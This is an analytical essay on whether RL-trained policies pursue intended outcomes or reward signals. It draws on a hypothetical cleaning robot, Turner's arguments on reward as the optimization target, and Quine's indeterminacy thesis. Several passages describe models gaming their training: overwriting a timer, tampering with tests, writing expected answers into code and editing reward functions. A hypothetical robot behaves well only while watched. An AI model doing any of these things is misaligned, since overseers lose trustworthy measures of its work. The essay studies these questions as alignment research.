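# Do trained policies have hidden goals? Underdetermination and indeterminacy between outcomes and signals

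## What does it mean for a trained policy to aim at an outcome or at a signal?

In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule assigns a number to what a program does in some environment, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and AI companies use it as one stage in training large language models. The result is a *policy*, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) represents the policy as a function π that takes in a situation and gives a probability for each available action.

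The number is the *reward*. In the same notation, a reward function R calculates it from the state of the world before an action, the action, and the state after it. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. Over many episodes, the algorithm looks for a policy whose total reward is high on average, with later rewards counting for a little less. The average is over the *training distribution*, which is the range of situations the episodes come from and how often each one occurs. A policy in real use will meet a different mix, including situations that never occurred in training.

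The *outcome* is the state of the world that designers want, such as a clean floor or a program that works. No training algorithm can take in a clean floor directly, so training has to use something that stands for it, called the *signal*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field's open questions, points out that reward "must be computed somewhere, such as a sensor or a set of transistors", which applies to board games as well as robots.

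"Signal" can mean a sensor reading, the verdict of a *grader*, or the reward number itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "grader" for the automated process that scores a model's outputs. These three signals can differ from one another and from the outcome. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training favours, gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second AI model. That agent could aim at passing tests, at a high score from the second model, at the reward that the algorithm uses, or at the copy of that reward in the log files. Editing the log would not raise the reward that the algorithm uses, but passing tests raises both numbers, so an agent that aims at the log could still do well in training.

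Even the reward number splits. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* separates the reward for a whole episode from the *return* on a single action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. A policy could aim at any of these signals. Language models usually get one reward, at the end of an episode. If we ignore the discount, the return on every action then equals that reward, so a policy that aims at the return behaves exactly like one that aims at the reward.

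A policy aims at the outcome, or is *outcome-directed*, if it chooses the outcome when it takes outcome and signal to conflict, and it is *signal-directed* if it chooses the signal in that case. The policy has to recognise the conflict, because a robot that leaves dirt behind only because it cannot detect it has made a mistake, which does not show what it aims at. A policy can aim at a clean floor in this sense without representing a clean floor internally. Similarly, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents the goal or has any desire to pursue it. They add that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour.

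### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and might therefore close its eyes. In a slightly more careful version of this example, an engineer trains a robot for 1,000 episodes. The robot has a dirt sensor facing the floor and earns a reward of 1 if the sensor reads zero when the episode ends. It also has a camera, which shows it the floor independently of the sensor. In all 1,000 episodes the sensor was right, and nothing in the training rooms could have fooled it. By the end of training, the robot cleans every floor in those rooms.

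Two hypotheses suggest themselves: the robot aims at a clean floor (call this O, for outcome), or it aims at a reading of zero (S, for signal). Under O it scrubs until the floor is clean. Under S it scrubs until the reading is zero, which in training happens at the same moment. The two hypotheses predict the same movements in every episode. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the effect on the odds, with D for the training record:

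$$\frac{P(O \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid O)}{P(D \mid S)} \times \frac{P(O)}{P(S)}$$

The first fraction on the right equals 1, so the odds don't change. Two people who start with odds of three to one and one to four in favour of the clean floor will keep those odds, even after a million more episodes of the same kind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this form to infer which reward function a policy appears to pursue. There too, if two reward functions make the observed behaviour equally likely, only the starting probabilities separate them.

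The result depends on an exact match between the predictions. If the training rooms had contained doormats, a signal-directed robot might sometimes have parked its sensor over one, and 1,000 episodes without this happening would count as evidence for O. The evidence favours neither hypothesis only because both aims predict the same behaviour in the training rooms. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such situations *non-distinguishing*, meaning that every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true one. Training in these situations creates no pressure against pursuing the stand-in. Højmark and colleagues describe the same problem in language models. As long as the grader rewards what the designers intended, nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a model is pursuing the grader's approval or the real task.

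Which one the robot is matters when it leaves the training rooms, even if it cleans the floor either way during training. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on coding agents, argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Its example is the coding agent that cheats on tests. If the agent cheats because it pursues reward in general, a more capable agent of the same kind has reason to find new ways of getting reward. If the cheating is a narrow habit that happened to be rewarded, the agent is unlikely to extend it to bold new strategies.

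### Four divergence cases, sixteen behaviours

A *divergence case* is a situation in which serving the outcome and serving the signal require different actions. In each of the four cases below, the cleaning robot's camera shows it the true state of the floor.

| Divergence case | Action that serves the floor | Action that serves the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Covered sensor: a cloth hangs over the sensor, which reads zero above a dirty floor | Clean the floor | Stop work |
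| False alarm: a dark knot in the wood makes the sensor read dirty above a clean floor | Return to the dock | Bleach the knot until the reading is zero |
| Loose paper: the floor is dirty, the sensor works, and a sheet of white paper lies within reach | Clean the floor | Slide the paper under the sensor |
| Low battery: there is charge for one job, a large spill outside the sensor's range or a few crumbs within it | Clean up the spill | Clean up the crumbs |

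*MONA* (2025) includes a small grid world, Camera Dropbox, that closely resembles these cases. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push every box into the hole. *MONA* defines both the reward the agent receives and one that captures the designers' intention, so the researchers can score any behaviour on each.

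Since each of the robot's four cases offers two actions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 complete behaviours. All sixteen fit the training record perfectly, because none of the four cases occurred in it. One of them serves the floor every time and is purely outcome-directed, at least as far as these cases go. One serves the reading every time. The other 14 are mixed: four serve the reading once, six serve it twice, and four serve it three times. (A policy that gives probabilities could also clean under the cloth seven times in ten, in which case the possibilities form a continuum and the sixteen are only its corners.)

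A policy with mixed aims can still follow a simple rule. A robot might, for example, settle for a clean floor or a zero reading, whichever takes less work. In training the only way to get either was to clean, so it cleaned. In the four cases, it stops under the cloth, leaves the knot alone, slides the paper under the sensor and picks up the crumbs, so its rule is neither "clean floor" nor "zero reading". *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a survey of the goals that training might produce in a future AI system, describes two kinds of mixture. In an *if-else compromise* the system pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in the rest, while in a *weighted compromise* it trades the goals off everywhere. The survey's example of an if-else compromise is an imagined system that pursues reinforcement except where its written rules are explicit and unambiguous. A maze experiment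 that the survey cites as evidence for stand-in goals has the same structure. A small neural network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay in the top right area, and it ended up heading first for the top right corner and only then for the cheese.

### Why the count gives no probabilities

We can't infer the probability that the robot is mixed by counting behaviours, because the result depends on how we count them, even though the robot stays the same. Fourteen of the sixteen behaviours are mixed, so treating the sixteen as equally likely gives 87.5 percent. Sorting them into three kinds (outcome, signal and mixed) and treating the kinds as equally likely gives 33 percent. Adding a fifth divergence case and again treating each behaviour as equally likely gives 30 in 32, or about 94 percent.

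All three rest on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each option when nothing is known to favour any of them. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against using this principle to predict the goals of AI systems. It points out that far more functions fit a neural network's training data than also do well beyond it, so counting would predict that networks hardly ever generalise, but they often do. A shorter post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, attributes the problem to not knowing the process that generates the options.

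For a policy, that process is learning, which is not equally likely to produce each of the sixteen. According to Shah and colleagues, which of several equally successful solutions a network learns depends on random effects, such as its starting weights, and on *inductive biases*, the tendency of a given network and algorithm to learn some patterns more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect stand-in goals to be easier to learn than the intended ones in many cases, because they use simpler features or bring reward more often. The robot's reading is a single number, whereas a clean floor is a pattern spread across a camera image, so learning may favour the reading. It might favour the clean floor instead if the robot's network could already recognise clean floors before training.

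*The behavioral selection model* gives a reason to expect fewer mixed behaviours in systems with very varied training. A patchwork of narrow motives does badly in each new environment, so training keeps strengthening whatever general motive does well in all of them. The same essay says a patchwork may suffice where developers use only a handful of reward schemes, and the cleaning robot had one. Nobody yet knows how to turn such considerations into firm numbers. In *AI Goals Forecast*, three forecasters put the probability that the pursuit of reinforcement would feature prominently in the goals of the same imagined AI system at 50, 5 and 20 percent. Their estimates for if-else compromises were much closer, at 80, 90 and 80 percent. Kokotajlo presents all of these as rough guesses.

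More training of the same kind would not narrow the spread, and adding cases where the outcome and the signal differ can train the policy to pursue the signal. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and it generally ignored the coin once they moved it. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, because the reward still came from reaching the coin. The cleaning robot's reward comes from the sensor, so an episode with a cloth over the sensor would reward the robot for stopping work and train it to pursue the reading. Before such episodes could help, the engineer would need a better way to measure how clean the floor is.

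### Two ways of not knowing

The engineer has only the 1,000 episodes to go on, so she does not know which of the two the robot aims at. Saying that she does not know can mean two different things.

If an observer can't tell whether the robot aims at the floor or at the reading, there may be an answer she hasn't found. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. For example, there may be a definite fact about whether a nephew who visits his rich aunt every Sunday cares about her or about her will, even if the visits look the same from outside. There may also be no answer to find, which philosophers call *indeterminacy*. A club whose rules have never mentioned guests does not have a secret rule about them. Similarly, the robot never met a conflict between floor and reading, so perhaps nothing in it amounts to aiming at one rather than the other.

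The difference matters for testing. A good enough test can discover whether the policy aims at the outcome or the signal if that question has an answer, but if it has none, covering the sensor with a cloth shows only how this robot behaves when its sensor is covered.

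## Does reinforcement learning make reward the policy's goal?

On one view, reward must be the trained policy's goal because reinforcement learning maximises reward. The cleaning robot would then have to aim at a zero reading, since that earns the reward, and there would be no need to test it by putting a cloth over the sensor. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, find this way of talking even in the field's most influential introductory textbook. They treat it as one case of a wider belief, which they call the *objective satisfaction assumption*, that training produces a model that satisfies its training objective.

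They reject the assumption because three errors separate the trained model $\hat{f}$ from the best possible one, $f^*$. If L measures how badly a model does across everything it will meet after training, then

$$L(\hat{f}) - L(f^*) = \text{optimization error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}$$

The training algorithm stops before it finds the best weights, the training data are only a sample of the inputs the model will receive, and a finite network cannot represent every function. Each of these limitations causes an error that cannot be negative and in practice is not zero.

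This rules out a perfect score, but a policy's score doesn't show what it aims at. A chess player can aim to win and still lose. The cleaning robot earned the full reward in every training room by the end of training, yet it may have been aiming at a clean floor all along. To see what training does to a policy's aims, we have to look at how the reward enters the calculation.

### One update, step by step

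In a *policy-gradient* method, the policy first plays through an episode. At each moment t it is in a situation $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. When the episode ends, the algorithm adds up the reward, R. For every action in the episode it then works out which small change to the weights, θ, would have made that action more likely in that situation. Finally it changes the weights in that direction, by an amount proportional to R:

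$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here α is a fixed step size. This is the update rule of REINFORCE, an early algorithm. Later algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) also limit how far one update can move the policy. Most versions subtract the usual reward from R, so that actions in better-than-usual episodes become more likely and actions in worse ones less likely.

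A hypothetical robot can either scrub a dirty patch or park, and it scrubs with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At θ = 0, that probability is 50 percent and the gradient of log p is 1 − p, or 0.5. If the robot scrubs and earns a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of scrubbing to 62 percent. A second rewarded scrub raises it to 71 percent. If the robot parks instead and earns nothing, θ does not change.

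The robot needs no idea of reward for any of this. R multiplies the size of the step in the formula, and the robot never receives it as an input. The formula gives every action in the episode the same credit, including useless ones such as turning left at the door. The credit for useless actions cancels out over many episodes, because they are no more common in good episodes than in bad ones. In the training rooms, the formula treats a robot that scrubs to get a clean floor exactly like one that scrubs to get a zero reading.

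A policy that never observes reward might still aim at it, just as a nephew can visit his aunt for the sake of her will without ever having seen it.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues against the quick answer in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). By the mechanism above, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and those need not be about reward. His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". It would also strengthen the thought "this pizza will be so rewarding", but only if the person had been thinking it. Enough episodes with that thought could produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake.

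Turner then replaces "reward", which he thinks misleads people, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a human presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in the can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and picking up trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has given it no reason to. One might ask why an early policy would not think "putting trash away leads to reward" and have that thought strengthened. Turner replies that if the room is blue, one could equally ask why it would not think "putting trash away leads to a blue wall".

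Turner argues that *convergence theorems*, which state conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to end up with a policy that earns the most reward possible, do not apply to real learners. The theorems seem to support the view that reinforcement learning makes reward the policy's goal, but they require the learner to try every action in every situation, and a real learner that did so would soon kill itself. Turner points out that a learner that met the theorems' conditions would become a drug addict. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, the algorithm would pass that value back, step by step, to wherever the learner was, and the learner would set off to get the drug.

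Another argument is that training selects for policies with high reward, so it should produce policies that pursue reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal. The floor and the reading were tied in the same way, which is why the odds between them were unchanged after 1,000 episodes.

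Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but did not produce creatures that pursue the spread of their genes above all else. Few people devote their lives to donating sperm or eggs, although this would leave more descendants than most careers. A single counterexample refutes the general rule that selecting for something yields an agent that pursues it, but does not show how often the rule fails. Turner claims only that the selection argument is too weak to establish its conclusion.

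Turner also argues that an agent that can foresee its own training, and already cares about putting trash away, would avoid pressing the reward button. It would see that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and that less trash would then reach the can. People who love their families stay away from heroin for a similar reason. This argument works only if the agent comes to care about trash first, which Turner expected in 2022.

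Turner credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, for the point that reward can optimize an agent that doesn't itself optimize for reward. Manufacturers, for example, have optimized bottle caps, which have no goals. He goes further and denies that reward represents anyone's goals. Designers often add a small reward for an intermediate step that they don't value in itself, such as approaching a dirty patch. Turner therefore regards a reward function as a schedule for strengthening behaviour.

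### A test by choice

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the pizza case, a reward optimizer would take the reward without the pizza. The agent doesn't need to represent reward internally or search for ways to get it.

Only one of the cleaning robot's four divergence cases, the low battery, has exactly this form. The robot can either clean the crumbs for a reward and leave the spill, or do the job that matters by cleaning the spill and get no reward. In the cloth and loose-paper cases, cleaning the floor also earns the reward, so a robot that cleans gives up only the chance to save some work. In the false alarm, the floor is clean whatever the robot does. A reward optimizer could therefore scrub under the cloth as a conscientious cleaner would, and an observer would detect it only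 when the battery ran low.

The definition concerns the choices a robot would make, so a robot can be a reward optimizer without ever having had a low battery. Eight of the sixteen behaviours pick the crumbs, but "reliably" requires the same choice across many situations of that kind. Many possible policies, such as one that picks the crumbs half the time, are therefore neither reward optimizers nor outcome-directed.

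Turner expected an agent to end up pursuing some aspect of whatever had gone along with reward in its past, with reward itself as at most a weaker, secondary value. For the cleaning robot, clean floors, zero sensor readings and the motion of scrubbing all went along with reward. So the robot may pursue the sensor reading, and thus be signal-directed, even if Turner is right that it is not a reward optimizer.

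### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025 language models were regularly cheating on their training tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. In his reply, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he divides the old essay into three claims. He stands by the first two, that the definition of reward does not make it the target and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. The third is a prediction that systems trained with reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal. He thinks the evidence so far supports it, but he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

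Turner has withdrawn an argument he made in 2022. He reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system pursued it early in training, when it would have no concept of reward. People, similarly, come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But before any reinforcement learning, language models have already learned to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it about rewards, graders and cheating. Thoughts about reward are therefore available from the first episode, and reward can strengthen them. Turner adds that models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and may act it out. He also thinks developers could easily make a language model prioritise reward on purpose, for instance by telling it to.

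Turner does not accept that cheating is evidence of reward optimization. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used "reward hacking" for two things that he distinguishes. In *reward optimization*, a system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the highest possible value. In *specification gaming*, it produces high-scoring output in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. According to Turner, nearly all the reward hacking observed up to the end of 2025 was specification gaming.

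The line between reward tampering and specification gaming is not always clear. A commenter on Turner's 2025 post describes a model that was supposed to make a program run fast but instead overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. If the timer is part of the reward function, the model tampered with its reward. Another commenter prefers to count the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming. The same question applies to the cleaning robot, because sliding paper under the sensor changes the reward function's input but not the function itself.

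Turner's evidence for the third claim is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic that tried to lead a Claude model, by gradual steps, towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the reward function was clearly broken. Turner sees this as what his essay predicted. The result is some evidence for him, but the rate could be low for other reasons. A model may fail to see that a file controls its reward, or may treat editing it as forbidden, and in such trials it never faces the choice that his definition describes. The count also covers only tampering. Turner says there were no experimental data on the other kind of reward optimization, in which a system leaves the mechanism alone and picks whatever it expects to score highest.

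Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter, in his view. Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a stretch of working before the answer, and sometimes it contains a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X". Turner lists four things this could reflect:

- loose wording, with "reward" standing for "doing well";
- a pattern from the training text, in which AIs talk about reward;
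- a plan in which reward is a means to something else;
- a wish for reward for its own sake.

His essay argued against only the last of these, and he concludes that the field needs more careful tests. In 2026, Højmark and colleagues attempted such a test by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Turner also published the conditions under which he would count his prediction as false. A system given a clear choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward would have to choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks. This behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns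 the reward. A second, stricter prediction concerns whether such behaviour can arise from reinforcement learning alone. One way to show that it can would be to repeat the result with a model that had never seen text about AI.

The last condition of Turner's first prediction makes the prediction harder to refute than the 2022 definition would suggest. A robot that always cleans up the crumbs and leaves the spill is a reward optimizer, because it chooses reward over the task every time. But it doesn't tamper with anything or deceive anyone, so it wouldn't count against the prediction. Reward optimizers in the original sense could therefore become common while Turner's forecast stayed formally correct.

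### The case that reward is the target

In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay addresses *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust actions directly without building a model of what the actions lead to. A *model-based* agent predicts the consequences of its options before choosing. If it chooses the option with the highest total predicted reward, it optimizes reward by construction. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world, but he doubts that any real trained system resembles it. His critics reply that people also plan, at least when a decision matters, and that any AI system worth worrying about will too.

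They also argue that the type of training algorithm does not determine the type of policy. A standard example from research on *meta-learning*, where a network learns how to learn, uses two levers. The good lever pays out 60 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and they occasionally swap without warning. A network without memory that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after a swap, until further training slowly changes its weights. Turner's account describes this network well.

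The same policy-gradient rule can also be used, over many swaps, to train a network that has a memory and sees its own recent payouts. Its weights stay fixed after training, but when a swap happens it pulls the old lever for a while and then switches to the other. The best strategy is to track the odds that a swap has happened. A miss is twice as likely from the bad lever (80 percent) as from the good one (40 percent), so each miss doubles those odds. If they start at 1 to 99, seven misses in a row bring them to 128 to 99, and switching becomes the better choice. Training favours networks that approximate this calculation because they collect more reward. So a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that keeps track of reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it.

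This defeats any argument that moves from "the algorithm only reinforces" to "the policy does not pursue reward". It does not show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the paying lever is the whole task, so doing the task and getting reward always coincide. Showing one would require a case where they diverge, such as a payout display that the network could rig while the real coins stopped coming.

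Critics also dispute Turner's claim that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever goes along with it. They argue that this holds only while the signal is accurate, which it rarely is in real training. Suppose 30 of the robot's 1,000 training rooms had contained a dark knot in the wood. A robot that ignored knots would earn an average reward of 0.97, and one that bleached them would earn 1, so training would favour pursuing the reading over cleaning the floor. Turner replies to this kind of argument that a policy learns only from what it actually tries, so if the robot never bleaches a knot, no update will strengthen bleaching. This reply is more convincing for the robot than for a language model, which has read about many kinds of cheating and may try some of them early in training.

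Both sides cite human behavior as evidence. Turner says that people learn to care about dogs and friends and then refuse to become addicts. One reply to his 2025 post suggests that many people would stimulate their brain's reward system directly if they could do so reliably, as drug addiction indicates, and that most avoid drugs mainly because drugs are a poor way of getting reward in the long run. On this view, caring about literal reward is a natural thing for an AI to learn. Another commenter thinks this is as unlikely as evolution producing people who want to fill test tubes with copies of their own DNA. Human behavior doesn't settle the disagreement, because we'd expect both someone who loves their family and a far-sighted pursuer of reward to avoid heroin.

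Some people take a middle position on language models. One commenter argues that o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, really does "want" to solve the task, in a sense of "task" that is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. For instance, o3 will tamper with testing code, but the commenter doubts that it would short-circuit its own reward given the chance. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay, thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely and cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on software tests, as a real example. He considers this compatible with the essay's basic point, which he still endorses, because the essay shows only that "a policy will optimize reward" isn't true by definition.

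Commenters disagree about how much it matters in practice whether a model wants the reward signal itself or only the outcomes it normally rewards. One argues that the distinction hardly matters after training, because a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Another replies that models may keep learning during use, in which case the signal will still be there. If developers expect a model to want the signal itself, they have more reason to protect the machinery that computes it.

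### What remains open

We can't tell what a policy aims at from the training method alone. In the critics' own examples, a network with memory and one without learned from the same rule, but only the one with memory follows reward when the levers swap. A policy's inputs, the accuracy of the signal and what the model knew beforehand also matter. Whether large language models aim at reward is an open empirical question, and one of the main reasons for expecting that they don't was the argument Turner withdrew.

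The dispute about reward does not settle whether a policy has a goal beyond its pattern of choices that we could discover. When Turner writes that different motives can produce identical behaviour, he speaks as if the motive exists and is only hard to identify, which is underdetermination. But his definition of a reward optimizer requires only a pattern of choices. Suppose a robot with a low battery cleans up the crumbs on wooden floors and the spill on tiled ones. By his definition, it is not a reward optimizer, but someone might still ask what, if anything, it is after beyond that pattern. Some philosophers would look for the answer in the history of selection that produced the robot, but that history contains only rooms in which the floor and the reading agreed.

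## How does "there is no fact" differ from "we cannot tell"?

An engineer who can't find out what her robot aims at may suspect that there is no fact to find out. Philosophers have argued about a similar suspicion since 1960, when W. V. Quine, writing about translation, claimed that some questions about what people mean have no answer, however much anyone learns about the speakers. His critics replied that he had shown only that the answers are hard to find.

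### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist translating the language of a people nobody has visited before. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To check it, she asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. At first she doesn't know which words mean yes and no. If the answers are always "Evet" or "Yok", she can repeat the speaker's remarks back to him and see which word he uses more often. That word probably means yes, since people tend to agree with what they have just said.

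With patience she can establish that speakers agree to "Gavagai?" in just those situations in which English speakers would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine treats this as an ordinary hypothesis, which may be right or wrong. But the word *gavagai* might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or to parts still attached to a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage and a set of attached parts, so speakers would agree in the same situations on any of these readings. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at a part of it.

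The linguist could point at the animal twice, a minute apart, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before. Speakers should say yes if gavagais are rabbits and no if they are rabbit stages. But to ask the question she needs the local expression for "the same". If she has translated some expression as "are the same", she can conclude from a yes that gavagais are rabbits, but if she has translated it as "are stages of the same animal", she can conclude from the same answer that they are rabbit stages.

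Quine thinks this can happen across a whole language. Two linguists could each write a complete manual for translating it into English. Both manuals would fit everything speakers are disposed to say in any situation, yet they would give incompatible translations of countless sentences. Quine denies that there is "an objective matter to be right or wrong about" where the manuals disagree. He gives no example of two such manuals, explaining that this would require doing the whole translation a second time without the usual hints from interpreters. His thesis therefore rests on an argument that rival manuals must be possible.

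Quine's linguist has far more to go on than the engineer. The two translation manuals agree about everything speakers would say, even in situations that never arise. The engineer's two hypotheses, that the robot aims at a clean floor and that it aims at a zero reading, agree only on 1,000 episodes and make different predictions once a cloth covers the sensor. The engineer would face the linguist's problem only if two descriptions of the robot agreed about the cloth, the knot, the paper, the battery and everything else it would ever do.

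### Why Quine puts translation below physics

Many readers thought the thesis rested on the rabbit example and tried to refute Quine by solving the puzzle. Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, answers that the example shows only that the reference of a single word is open, and that the whole sentence "Gavagai" has a good translation. His main argument starts from physics.

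Quine expects wide agreement that two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still both fit every truth about observable events, at all places and times, observed or not. Suppose we meet a foreign physicist. We can translate his reports of observations by seeing what prompts them. For his theoretical sentences, we have little more to go on than whether they imply the same observations as our translations. Since A and B imply the same observations, we may be able to translate him as believing either one. More experiments won't help us choose, because both theories fit every result. Asking him won't help either, because he would answer in the language we are trying to translate.

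Quine allows that one translation may be much simpler than the other, which would guide our choice. But the two might also be about equally simple, and then we would choose whichever we happened to find first.

Even if we accept A as true and reject B as false, we can still translate the foreigner either way. Quine therefore calls the indeterminacy of translation "additional" to the underdetermination of physics. He also denies that studying the foreigner's brain could remove it, since the problem is "not one of hidden facts". He distinguishes expecting a distinct physical mechanism behind every truly distinct mental state from expecting one behind every distinction that people can phrase in everyday talk about the mind. The distinction between "it wants the floor clean" and "it wants the reading at zero" is phrased in such talk, so a Quinean would ask whether it reflects any real difference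 in the robot.

How much indeterminacy of translation one has to accept depends on how much of physics one thinks the observations leave undetermined. Someone who thinks they leave only the most speculative theories undetermined has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those theories. Quine thought that even claims about the ordinary traits of ordinary bodies were undetermined.

### Chomsky's objection

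The linguist Noam Chomsky had already objected to the thesis in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (Chomsky, 1969). He argues that a theory of someone's language goes beyond its evidence just as every interesting scientific theory does. Rival theories can therefore always fit the same evidence, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts in physics. On this view, the engineer would have the same problem with her robot as anyone who studies a thing through its effects. Chomsky also disputes Quine's account of language learning, in which knowing a language means having a network of sentences linked to one another and to the stimuli that prompt them.

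Quine replied to Chomsky that the indeterminacy of translation is "parallel but additional" to the underdetermination of theories. Michael Friedman quotes the reply in *Physicalism and the indeterminacy of translation* (1975). Quine claims that even given the whole truth about nature, including everything that nobody will ever observe, there would be no right choice between the translation manuals.

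### What Friedman adds

According to Friedman, Quine's thesis has two forms that Quine's readers have trouble keeping apart. In the epistemological form, not even all the possible evidence determines the translation, while in the ontological form, not even all the facts do. The ontological form would be trivially false if our favourite translation manual could count as one of the facts, so Quine limits the facts to those of physics, which he regards as our most basic theory of the world. On this formulation, a question is indeterminate if the complete physical truth leaves it open.

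Quine later gave much the same explanation in an essay that appears alongside Friedman's in the anthology *Contemporary Materialism* (Moser and Trout, 1995). By "no fact of the matter" he means that both manuals are compatible with the same arrangement of elementary particles, including their states and relations, whether or not anyone could discover that arrangement. "I speak of a physical condition and not an empirical criterion," he writes.

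Friedman uses chemistry to show how "we cannot tell" differs from "there is no fact." Like every theory, chemistry goes beyond all possible observations, so "we cannot tell" applies to it in principle. But the truths of physics determine the truths of chemistry, so there is a fact about which chemical theory is right.

Physics can determine another subject in two ways. In what Friedman calls strong reduction, each notion of the other subject corresponds to a single physical property, as temperature corresponds to mean kinetic energy. In weak reduction, each notion corresponds to a long, perhaps endless, list of physical states, any one of which is enough. Many philosophers think pain is like this, because different physical states could play the role of pain in different creatures. Goals could be like this too. Two robots with quite different weights might both aim at the reading, so an engineer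 who finds no pattern of weights common to all such robots has not shown that their goals are unreal.

Friedman accepts Quine's view that physics fixes all the facts, but thinks Quine's argument does not establish that there is no fact about which translation is correct. At most, it shows that speakers' actual and possible behaviour does not determine a single translation. Facts about speakers' brains, and about the physical relations between their words and the things around them, might decide between two translation manuals that fit all of that behaviour equally well. To exclude these facts, Quine has to assume that only behaviour could bear on what words mean.

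Quine defends this assumption by pointing out that children learn to speak from other people's observable behaviour alone. Friedman replies that we also learn about electrons from the behaviour of ordinary objects, but the ordinary objects don't determine the facts about electrons. Quine also argues that whatever goes on inside speakers could vary freely without disturbing communication. Friedman compares this to arguing that chemical structure can't explain the properties of tap water, river water and sea water, because some other structure might in principle have produced the same properties. In fact, all three share a structure, and it explains their properties.

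Friedman thinks we can find out only through science whether there is a fact about translation. Quine is "betting on the future course of science", and Friedman sees no reason to prefer his bet to the opposite one.

### The step from tests to facts

The fact that no test could settle a question does not by itself show that the question has no answer. That conclusion needs the further premise that if there were a fact, some test would reveal it. The premise is false for a robot that cleans the floor whenever a person is in the room and otherwise does whatever brings the reading to zero. No test that the engineer attends in person could distinguish it from a robot that always cleans the floor, but there would still be a fact about what it does when she leaves.

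Quine does not generally infer that there is no fact from the evidence being insufficient to settle a question. He believes in electrons, though he thinks the evidence underdetermines our theory of them. He does make a similar inference about meaning, where he takes behaviour to be all there is. Pagin (1995) counts him among several philosophers who deny that mental factors that only the speaker can know determine what words mean. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) distinguishes the claim that several conflicting translations fit all the observable data from the claim that there is no fact about which is correct, and calls the second more striking.

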